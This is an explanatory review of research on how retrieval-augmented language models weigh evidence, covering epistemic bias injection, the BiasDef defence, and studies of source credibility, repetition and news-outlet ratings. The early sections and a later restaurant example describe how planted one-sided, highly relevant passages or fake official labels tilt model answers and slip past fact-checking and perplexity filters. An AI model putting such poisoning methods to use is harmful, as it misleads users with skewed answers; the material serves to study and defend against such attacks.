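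Without an attack, the average score of the answers was close to that of the retrieved passages, so the answers mostly had the same lean as the passages. When planted passages moved the retrieved average in one direction, the answers moved the same way, and more planted passages had a stronger effect. The shift was similar for Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, so using a larger model did not protect against the attack. None of these is a current leading model, and newer systems that run several searches before answering might find more of the missing arguments.

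The attack had less effect on questions that left less room for disagreement. On the controversial topics, 86% to 88% of the planted passages were both more relevant than the original ones and clearly one-sided. The share fell to 72% to 76% on questions adapted from HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, and to 44% to 50% on Reddit conversations.

The models gave one-sided answers even though their instructions told them to consider the arguments and evidence carefully and think critically. A model that sees only one side's best arguments may find little in them to criticise. The instructions also told the models to reach their own conclusion rather than just summarise the passages, which may have encouraged them to take a side. Asking the models what an opponent would say might work better.

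### Why ordinary filters miss the passages

WikiCheck, an automatic tool that compares sentences with Wikipedia, judged fewer statements false in the planted passages than in the original pages. It couldn't settle about 70% of the sentences in either group. Of the rest, it found support for 73% to 79% in the planted passages and 63% in the original pages. A filter based on these verdicts would tend to remove the original pages first.

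These figures also raise doubts about how accurate the planted passages were, because WikiCheck judged 21% to 27% of their checkable sentences to be false. The designers attribute these verdicts to sentences losing their context and to mistakes by the tool, which may explain many of them. They also say they instructed the model to be factually correct, but the prompt printed in their paper asks only for a persuasive article with a given stance. The experiment therefore shows that the passages can get past an automatic fact-checker, but not that every statement in them is true.

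Filters that look for unnatural text are unlikely to do better. They often use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words and is high for garbled writing. In Gong and colleagues' tests, perplexity could not reliably separate the edited documents from ordinary ones, even though the edited ones contained an artificial string of words. The passages used in epistemic bias injection are fluent and contain no such string.

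Choosing more varied passages helps somewhat. One common method, maximal marginal relevance, gives a passage a lower score if it resembles those already chosen. Another, SMART, also checks for contradictions between passages. When five or ten passages were planted, they still made up about a fifth or more of the passages chosen by each method. Both methods also lost between 42% and 65% of the relevant original passages that the system retrieved without an attack.

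### BiasDef

To succeed, a planted passage must be more relevant than its competitors for the system to retrieve it, and it must lean to one side to change the answer. The designers' own defence, BiasDef, therefore looks for a group of highly relevant passages whose scores differ from those of the rest.

The system first fetches 20 candidates for the five places. BiasDef splits them at a similarity threshold *t*, so that one group is less similar to the question and the other more similar. It then compares how the polarization scores are distributed in the less similar group, *L*, and the more similar group, *R*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

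KL(*L* ‖ *R*) = Σ *L*(*y*) ln(*L*(*y*) / *R*(*y*))

The sum runs over the possible scores *y*. The result is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more. BiasDef tries many thresholds, keeps the one with the largest divergence and discards every passage that scores above it. The model then answers from the five most relevant passages that remain.

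Suppose ten candidates have similarities between 0.60 and 0.69 and scores spread evenly from −1 to 1. The other ten have similarities between 0.80 and 0.89 and scores close to 0.9. The two groups differ most when the threshold is between 0.69 and 0.80, so BiasDef discards the second ten.

The designers prove that this threshold is the best possible if every planted passage is more relevant than every original one. When the two kinds overlap in relevance, the method makes mistakes. An attacker could also try to escape detection by using milder passages, but these would have less effect on the answers.

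In the experiments, BiasDef removed much more of the bias than the other methods. This table shows how much of it was left in the DeepSeek model's answers, calculated from the ratios the designers report:

| Method | Bias left in answers |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Random noise added to the question's vector | 95% |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 68% |
| SMART | 60% |
| BiasDef | 16% |

This is a 6.3-fold reduction. The reduction was 5.1-fold for Llama-3-8B and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1. On the other collections, it was 4.9-fold for the HotpotQA questions and 2.5-fold for the Reddit conversations. The filter added less than half a second to each answer.

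BiasDef failed seriously on some questions, which the averages don't show. It removed every planted passage for over 70% of the questions, but planted passages still took up about 14% of the places overall, so they must have filled around half of the places or more on average for the remaining questions. BiasDef also makes retrieval worse when there is no attack, because the published procedure always discards the passages above some threshold. The measure of how many relevant original passages the system retrieved fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

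The test also favours BiasDef because every stage relies on the same score. The attacker uses it to choose extreme passages, BiasDef uses it to find them, and the researchers use it to measure the bias in the answers. A careful argument and a half-truth on the same side can get the same score, so a smaller change in the score doesn't show that the answers misled people less.

### Balance and accuracy

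A set of passages is balanced if it gives similar weight to the different sides, and accurate if it leads a reader to the conclusion that the full evidence supports. A good answer to whether people should become vegetarian will probably include several views, because the question depends partly on values. But a balanced set can mislead readers on a question that research has largely settled.

Suppose someone asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The ten most relevant passages are reviews of large studies, and all report that it does not. The other ten are personal stories, news about court cases and general articles about vaccines, some of them hostile. As in the BiasDef example above, the highly relevant passages all take one side, while the less relevant ones are spread across both. BiasDef would discard the reviews and leave the model with the other ten passages.

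The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the lean of the original passages is unrelated to their relevance. Here, the passages with the best evidence are both the most relevant and the most one-sided.

The middle of the scale can be misleading too. A score of 0 is roughly the average of the articles the language model wrote to set up the scale, and it was told to cover a range of viewpoints. For the vaccine question, it might write as many articles against the vaccine as for it, which would put the middle halfway between the two camps, far from where the evidence points.

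Corrections can also look like attacks, because they can move the average score just as planted passages would. If a database contains several stories that blame Harbour Café for the illness, and the health office and local papers then report the virus at the school, the new passages will be relevant and all on one side. The designers use the term epistemic bias only for covert changes by an outsider, but the score contains no information about who published a passage or why.

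In their work on search rankings, Ziems and colleagues warn that giving every viewpoint equal visibility could amplify misinformation. They advise choosing carefully which topics to balance. They also discuss a different goal of favouring factual and neutral documents and leaving out the most polarised ones, but note that some questions have no neutral document.

BiasDef's designers partly address the problem by arguing that epistemic bias injection works poorly where there is a strong factual consensus, because accurate passages that depart far from it are hard to write. But they list vaccine safety, along with climate policy, among the "genuinely contested questions". The Facebook study by Allen, Watts and Rand also suggests that accurate material against a consensus isn't so hard to find, since the *Chicago Tribune* article only reported one doctor's death under a suggestive headline.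 The polarization score can't determine which questions are open, so someone still has to decide.

The experiments are good evidence that a few planted passages can tilt answers to open questions, and that the passages' combined relevance and lean can be used to detect them. They don't show whether BiasDef makes answers more accurate. Testing that would require questions with well-established answers, a count of the sound passages that the filter removes, and people who judge the answers against the evidence instead of by their polarization score. Until that is tested, it would be safer to treat the pattern as a reason to look for more evidence and check the passages' sources than to delete them automatically.

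## Which features of a page persuade a model

An attacker who plants one-sided passages relies on their relevance to get them into the prompt. If the prompt also contains passages from the other side, the model still has to choose which to rely on. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied that choice using real web pages.

The researchers had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant excerpt of each page, about 365 words on average. A model then read one excerpt for "yes" and one for "no", and answered the question from those two texts alone. They paired each excerpt with at least five from the other side and showed each pair in both orders, because order can also affect the answer. An excerpt's win rate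 is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported.

The models were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1, all from 2023 and long out of date. Readability made no difference to how often an excerpt won, but excerpts more similar to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. That exception may mean little, because the GPT-4 result is based on only 38 excerpts.

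Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" excerpts, mostly with Claude Instant, and compared the resulting change in win rate with the change from just adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

| Purpose of the edit | Examples | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant | Opening with "The following text is about the question", adding keywords, adding a sentence that makes the answer obvious | Higher |
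| More credible or informative | Adding scientific references, contact details or background, using a neutral or technical tone | None, or lower |

They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that matter to people. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Claude Instant had no real references to add and presumably made them up, so a model that ignored them did nothing wrong. The comparison with people comes from earlier studies, because no people judged the same excerpts. The prompts also left out web addresses and dates, so the experiment did not test how models treat a publisher they know.

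### Being cited and being believed

The result for references seems to conflict with research on generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that chatbots will use them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews this research. In the field's founding experiment, GPT-3.5 answered questions from five web pages, one of which the researchers had edited. Adding references raised the edited page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 24.6%, adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

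The models in the two experiments are about the same age, so the results more likely differ because the researchers measured different things. A chatbot can quote a page at length and still reject its conclusion. The GEO result has not held up well either. According to Martinez, a later benchmark found a significant benefit in only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area, and in none for question answering.

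*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave each model two product reviews that differed in one feature and recorded which one it cited first. The models nearly always cited a review of the right product before a review of the wrong one, and the review listed first before the one listed second. Confident wording and evidence for claims had smaller effects. GPT-5.2 cited a confident review first almost five times as often as a hedged one, and a review with evidence about twice as often as one without. A neutral tone made a reliable difference for at most three of the six models.

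Relevance therefore still matters for newer models, although choosing a review of the right product is an easy test. The three researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company, and wanted to know how to get a client's page cited. They did not measure whether the model believed the page.

### The same fact from different sources

To find out whether the source matters when nothing else differs, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables were identical except for one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the model's choice:

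SP = P(*A* | sources named) − P(*A* | no sources named)

Here P(*A*) is the probability that the model assigns to table A's answer. If it rises from 50% to 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points.

The 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly produced similar rankings. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also ranked higher.

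Models can therefore use a source's apparent credibility when relevance and style are equal, which Wan and colleagues' experiment could not show. It is less clear whether they should follow this ranking. Schuster and colleagues say the ranking is a description, not a recommendation, and point out that lobbyists can capture institutions.

In less controlled tasks, the source can outweigh the content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models on searches that people delegate, such as finding a product or a hotel. The models chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than its rival from a disfavoured source. When the item from the disfavoured source met one requirement fewer, they almost never chose it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models' preferences vary more among news sources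 than among shops or academic publishers, a difference that tests using invented newspapers can't detect.

Apparent credibility seems to matter less in training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that made false claims. The models' beliefs in those claims were equally strong whether the documents mentioned real institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat.

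### Repetition

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
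| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models kept their preference for the government agency when shown one table, but favoured the social media claim when shown two, even when both came from the same user. Two users may have copied each other, so it is reasonable to give their agreement little weight. It is much harder to justify a 30-point change caused by the same user's table appearing twice.

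People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Schuster and colleagues' experiment does not show that models make the mistake for the same reason.

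Repetition is common in news because many outlets print the same agency story or press release. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. Merging all reports of an event into one would remove the copies, but it would also hide any independent confirmations.

Schuster and colleagues tried an instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. It helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as if the repeated table appeared only once. The training minimised

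*L* = 0.2 · KL(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*U*)) + 0.8 · KL(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*R*))

where *T* is the original model, *S* is the model in training, *U* is a prompt without repetition and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL is the same divergence that BiasDef uses, and here it measures how far the two models' answers differ. The part with *U* preserves the original preferences, and the part with *R* penalises any change due to repetition.

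The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government agency disagreed with social media. Before training, the model preferred the agency by only 3.4 points without repetition, so one extra copy of a claim affected its preference far more than the source did. The test used the same kind of tables as the training, and it is unclear whether the method would work on news articles that repeat a claim in different words.

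### Recognising the better source without relying on it

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how credible an excerpt was, and the ratings had little to do with which excerpts won. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, examined this gap in 13 models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. Their 500 invented scenarios involve five cues:

- the identity of the source
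- its track record
- the quality of its current evidence
- whether several reports come from independent observations
- when the reported event happened

The researchers also varied the order of the reports in the text, which should not matter.

To test track records, they had two sources support different answers, A and B. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the records, left everything else unchanged, and calculated

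Δ = P(*B* | B's source has the better record) − P(*B* | A's source has the better record)

where P(*B*) is how often the model chose B. The table gives this effect in percentage points, along with the effects of changing other features. For text order, the sign shows only the direction.

| Model | Identified the better record | Track record | Evidence quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
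|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

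All seven models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, since the evidence leaves the matter open. Still, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss between two answers. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the records are taken at face value, the probability that the better source is right is

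(7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 7/8

A model that has to choose should therefore always follow the side with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did, unless something else in the scenario favours the other side.

Event time was the only cue that strongly affected all seven models. Evidence quality had little effect on any of them, even though low-quality records lacked part of the identifier and might concern a different item. The models differed most on track record and independence. The main results include tests of whether models could trace a report to its origin, but no separate figure for the source's identity.

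The results in the independence column depend on how the reports are arranged. In the table, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points. It changed them by 42.3 points in another comparison, where two speakers either passed on one shared observation or reported separate ones.

Repeating the relevant facts next to the question led some models to use them. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of track record from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. Organising the facts by source added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored track records under every prompt version. As with spin, a model may need an explicit instruction to use what it can already recognise.

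### Newer models or different tests

The experiments on repetition and on the five cues gave conflicting results about copies. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by only 2.0 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated a report, by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 58.7 points with a separate observation. A careful reader would respond in much the same way, but Schuster and colleagues found nearly the opposite in older models, including Qwen2.5.

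Newer models may be better at discounting copies. But the tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios specify which observation each report comes from, while Schuster and colleagues' tables give only a name. Schuster and colleagues also took the answer directly from the model's probabilities, without letting it reason first. Separating these explanations would require running the same test on both generations of models.

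When a single experiment includes several generations of models, the newer ones are not consistently better. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Sol, the effect of track record rose from 6.3 to 100 points, but the effect of independence in the main test fell from 70.2 to 0.7. Track record had almost no effect on the three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters (versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8).

### Confidence

A forced choice doesn't show how sure a model is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models' confidence follows Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that evidence should raise or lower. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and had the models state their confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

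| Evidence shown | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the correct answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The same, plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Only conflicting sentences | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Model confidence rose with supporting evidence and fell with conflicting evidence, but it was too high throughout. Contradictions barely lowered it when the supporting sentences were also present. Irrelevant evidence should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence about as much as conflicting evidence did.

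These figures measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, not in one fixed hypothesis. A model that adopts a false answer from conflicting evidence can therefore remain confident while following the evidence. This may explain GPT-3.5's results on mathematical problems, where conflicting evidence raised its confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

Kim and colleagues also gave two models evidence containing the correct answer, attributed either to a reputable source or to an anonymous post or private individual. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable source but answered more accurately with the anonymous or private one. Both models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

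### Is relevance a sensible cue?

A model can reasonably follow the most relevant page if the retrieval system returns only honest ones. One of Wan and colleagues' questions was whether coral snakes live in Africa. A "yes" excerpt stated that Old World coral snakes do, while a "no" excerpt described where coral snakes live in the southern United States. Both may be accurate, but a model should follow the "yes" excerpt because only that one addresses the question. Martinez similarly argues that the results do not make credibility irrelevant, because a model with limited and conflicting evidence first follows the text that seems to answer the question directly.

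But relevance shows that a page is useful for a question, not that its account is fair. How much a feature *c* should raise trust in a page depends on the ratio

P(*c* | fair page) / P(*c* | misleading page)

If the ratio is 1, the feature gives no reason to trust the page. Any writer can add keywords, restate the question or sound confident, so the ratio for these features will be close to 1. It may fall below 1 if people with something to sell work harder at them than careful reporters do.

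The owner of a rival restaurant could publish the Harbour Café item under the heading "Does Harbour Café make people ill?", attribute it to a "Harbour Food Safety Bulletin", and post copies on several websites. Without any change to the item's text, the heading would make it more relevant, the name would make it look official, and the copies would make it seem better supported. *Source Preference in the Wild* found that just relabelling an item with a preferred source made models choose it more often.

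An edit that makes a page more persuasive to a model can also make the page less likely to reach the model's prompt. Martinez describes an experiment with 171,003 documents in which rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results and reduced final citations by 6%.

A good track record and independent confirmation are much harder to fake, since they depend on years of reporting or on other people's observations. The prompt supplied both in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, but a real web page rarely includes a count of how often its publisher has been right, so even a model that would use a track record has to find it elsewhere.

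## Rating news outlets, and using the ratings

When a web page doesn't show how often its publisher has been right, a model may have learned something about the publisher in training. This helps only if the model rates the outlet roughly correctly and the rating affects how much weight it gives the outlet's reports. In experiments so far, models rate outlets moderately well but make little use of the ratings.

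### Agreement with expert ratings

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only an outlet's web address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. The paper's 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and 7,523 outlets. The researchers compared the models' ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings of news sites, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

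The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, because they probably learned from much the same text.

These averages cover the 3,077 outlets that all nine models rated. At least one model declined to rate each of the other 59%. Models knew less about unpopular sites, and larger models declined more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Models are least likely to know small local papers like the one that printed the Harbour Café item.

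Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of each outlet's homepage and had them label the outlet reliable or unreliable. The models caught between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. A model can catch most unreliable outlets just by being strict, so these rates don't necessarily show better judgement than a correlation of 0.50 does. GPT-4o mini also rejected 32% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%.

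The task was also coarser, since it used a two-way label. The models often agreed with MBFC more than 90% of the time on outlets it rates as high or low in credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium ones unreliable. A rank correlation counts mistakes in how models order these medium outlets, many of which a two-way label hides. Models can apparently tell the best outlets from the worst but are much less dependable on those in between, where a lot of accurate but misleading text probably appears.

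### Political lean

For 2,683 of the outlets, Yang and Menczer also had a measure of political lean, which shows whether Democrats or Republicans share the outlet more on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's rating, because the experts tend to rate the left-leaning outlets in this set higher. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning outlets. (The abstract attributes this bias to all nine, but for GPT-4 and o1-mini it was not statistically significant.)

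Instructions easily changed the models' political lean. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when given the role of a Republican. In the role of an Independent, five showed no significant lean, and all nine gave ratings closer to the experts' than they did without a role. Yang and Menczer warn that a chatbot tailored to a user's politics might therefore favour outlets the user already agrees with.

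Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The researchers think this happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so a model may mistrust an honest conservative outlet that uses some of the same vocabulary. They don't think it shows a partisan preference. Both studies treat the experts' ratings as correct, so a lean in those ratings would distort the results.

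### Reputation, wording or standards

A model could rate an outlet by recalling its reputation, by reacting to words on its pages, or by checking it against standards, as NewsGuard's staff do. The evidence that models recall reputation is fairly good. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT only an outlet's web address, Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of their performance therefore came from memory or from the address itself. Yang and Menczer likewise suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data.

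Relying on reputation can be a reasonable method. It resembles lateral reading, in which a reader judges a source by looking up what others say about it. But a model that does this from memory can't judge an outlet that nobody has written about. Yang and Menczer also point out that someone could set up fake review sites to get favorable reviews of an outlet into the training data.

Loru and colleagues asked the models for keywords that explained each label. For reliable outlets, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often picked "local news" from the homepage; for unreliable ones, frequent choices included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The researchers conclude that the models may depend on word associations instead of standards. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible output replaces verification.

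The keywords are only indirect evidence, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its label. Unreliable sites may also use "deep state" more often than reliable ones. A stronger test would be to change the vocabulary of a well-known outlet's homepage and check whether the label changes. If models do treat "local news" as a sign of quality, the Harbour Café item would benefit.

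Models can apply some standards to an article when a prompt spells them out. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, had one model and three experts judge 352 Italian news articles on six criteria. Agreement between the model and the experts was good on the type of news, on whether the article opened with a factual summary and on whether it negatively targeted someone. It was fair on bias and sensational language. In their summary, the researchers don't list headline accuracy, the criterion most relevant to the *Chicago Tribune* story, in either group. They compared the model with the experts only where the experts agreed with each other, which probably left out the hardest articles.

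Pratelli and colleagues excluded standards that depend on information outside an article's text, such as who owns and funds the outlet and whether another outlet covered the same event. A reader would need that kind of information to find out that a rival restaurant owner published the Harbour Café item.

### A benchmark for using source reliability

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that tests whether models act on what they know about news outlets. It pairs 4,248 questions that have numeric answers with 132 outlets. Some questions are trivia or real search queries, and others concern statistics that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. The outlets are divided equally among six groups, one for each combination of high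 or low reliability and three levels of popularity.

In each trial, a model first answers the question. The next prompt states that a named outlet gave a particular answer and asks, "What do you think now?" The researchers produced the outlet's answer by multiplying the true one by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so four of the five possible claims are false. If *t* is the true answer, *c* the claim, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the model's answers before and after it, then

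update size = |*a*₂ − *a*₁|

improvement = |*a*₁ − *t*| − |*c* − *t*|

Improvement is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. Suppose the true answer is 100, the model's first answer is 80, the outlet's claim is 50, and the model's revised answer is 65. The update size is 15, and the improvement is 20 − 50 = −30. The model's answer has moved halfway toward a less accurate claim, and its error has grown from 20 to 35.

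Source discernment is the rank correlation, over many trials, between update size and the outlet's reliability according to a composite of expert ratings. It is high if the model changes its answer more for reliable outlets. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between update size and improvement, so it is high if the model changes its answer more for claims that would bring it closer to the truth. Users seem to want source discernment. In a survey of 144 American chatbot users, 96% agreed that a chatbot should update more for more reliable sources.

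### Results for 13 models

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran about 670,000 trials. The table shows seven of the 13 models, with both kinds of discernment on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when the outlet's claim was false.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
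| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was between 0.019 and 0.06 for all 13 models, so an outlet's reliability had almost no influence on their answers. Popularity had slightly more influence, correlating with update size at 0.07 overall, compared with 0.03 for reliability. Both effects are tiny, but Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

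Newer models did better on truth discernment in all four pairs that the researchers compared, and larger models did better in three of four. Source discernment showed no such trend, rising from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then falling with GPT-5. A model that reasons better can more easily notice that a number is implausible, but it can't work out which outlets have a good record by reasoning alone.

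The scores understate what a sensible model could achieve, because update size depends on the scale of the question. One question may ask for a percentage and another for a figure in the millions. A model that moved 90% of the way toward every reliable outlet's claim and 10% of the way toward every unreliable one's would still make its largest updates on the questions with the largest numbers, so its source discernment would be well below 1.

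A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two outlets on the same question with the same multiplier. The models updated more for the more reliable outlet in 51% to 52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%. Ties count as half, and there must have been many, since the models kept their first answer in about 48% of all trials. But even if half the pairs were ties, a model that always updated more for the more reliable outlet in the other half would score 75%, so the conclusion that reliability hardly mattered still holds.

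Truth discernment has a different problem of scale. A model that always moved halfway toward the claim would tend to get a negative score, because it would update most on the most extreme claims, which are usually the worst. This could explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.25. It also means a score near zero may already reflect some resistance to extreme claims.

Outside information helped models least on the questions they knew least about. The more accurate a model's first answers were on a set of questions, the more often its updates on that set moved toward the truth, with a correlation of 0.58. People often use retrieval to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but those gaps also leave the model with less basis for judging what it retrieves.

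### Rating an outlet without acting on the rating

Models may show low source discernment because they can't distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones, or because they can but don't use the distinction when answering. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer, and to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for less reliable ones.

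| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings and the expert ratings | 0.41 |
| Update size and the model's own ratings | 0.46 |
| Update size and the expert ratings | 0.089 |

The models' ratings matched the experts' only moderately, and somewhat less well than in Yang and Menczer's study. The models also followed their own ratings inconsistently, even though the prompt had just told them to follow them. Similarly, models can recognise spin in a medical abstract and still rate the treatment too highly.

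The figure of 0.46 is hard to interpret. The effect of scale keeps it below 1 even for a model that follows its ratings perfectly. But the prompt shows the claim before asking for the rating, so an absurd claim might lead a model both to rate the outlet lower and to change its answer less. That would link ratings to updates even if the outlet's name made no difference, and would help explain why the correlation with the expert ratings is so much lower. Asking for the rating first would prevent the claim from affecting it.

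Source type had a clearer effect in the earlier experiments with conflicting tables, perhaps because the models compared two named sources side by side and the prompt made each source's type obvious. In Learn2Discern, a model is given one outlet at a time and must recall its type.

### Prompts and their costs

Asking for a rating first raised source discernment, but only to 0.089. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried three other prompts:

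- Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well models responded to the accuracy of claims.
- Asking the model to check whether its original answer was correct made it more likely to keep a correct one.
- Describing the task as Bayesian updating, with the outlet's reliability as the strength of the evidence, improved source discernment but lowered truth discernment. Models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones.

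The results table probably pools all five prompts, so its figures include the benefit of these prompts. Its margins of error for source discernment, about 0.008, fit a pooled sample and would be about twice as large for the plain prompt alone. Source discernment may be even lower with the plain question "What do you think now?", which is closer to ordinary use.

### Reliable outlets with unreliable claims

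In Learn2Discern, reliable outlets are no more accurate than unreliable ones. The researchers assigned claims to outlets without regard to reliability so that they could measure the effects of reliability and accuracy separately. This is a good way to find out what influences a model, but following the more reliable outlet couldn't make the answers more accurate. A model that always followed Reuters would have adopted a false number in four out of five trials.

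The Bayesian prompt may therefore have made answers worse partly because of the experiment's design. The prompt encouraged large updates when a claim was attributed to a reliable outlet, and most of those claims were wrong. On the real web, where reliable outlets are right more often, the same prompt might improve answers. Testing this would require claims that the outlets had actually published.

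The claims tested in Learn2Discern are also simple false numbers, not half-truths. Models that neglect source credibility when judging false numbers might do the same with half-truths.

Its newest model, GPT-5, is from August 2025. The newer experiment on five cues showed that some current models, such as GPT-6 Sol, can use a track record stated in the prompt. No one has yet tested whether they also use what they learned about real outlets in training.

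### The hearsay objection

The prompt in Learn2Discern includes only a claim that an outlet gave a certain answer, which the model can't check. A sensible reader might discount this hearsay whichever outlet it names. On this view, low source discernment reflects caution about whoever passed on the claim, and a model that had found the report itself would give more weight to the outlet.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, using 2,000 trials per model for each new wording. One wording told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this answer. The other presented the claim as a search result.

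| Wording | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet "said" it | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Verified by a web search | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Shown as a search result | 0.034 | 0.002 |

None of these scores differs significantly from zero or from the score with the original wording. The margin of error is about 0.044 either way, so the test could have missed a small improvement but not a large one. The test covers only two small models, and they had not really searched for anything.

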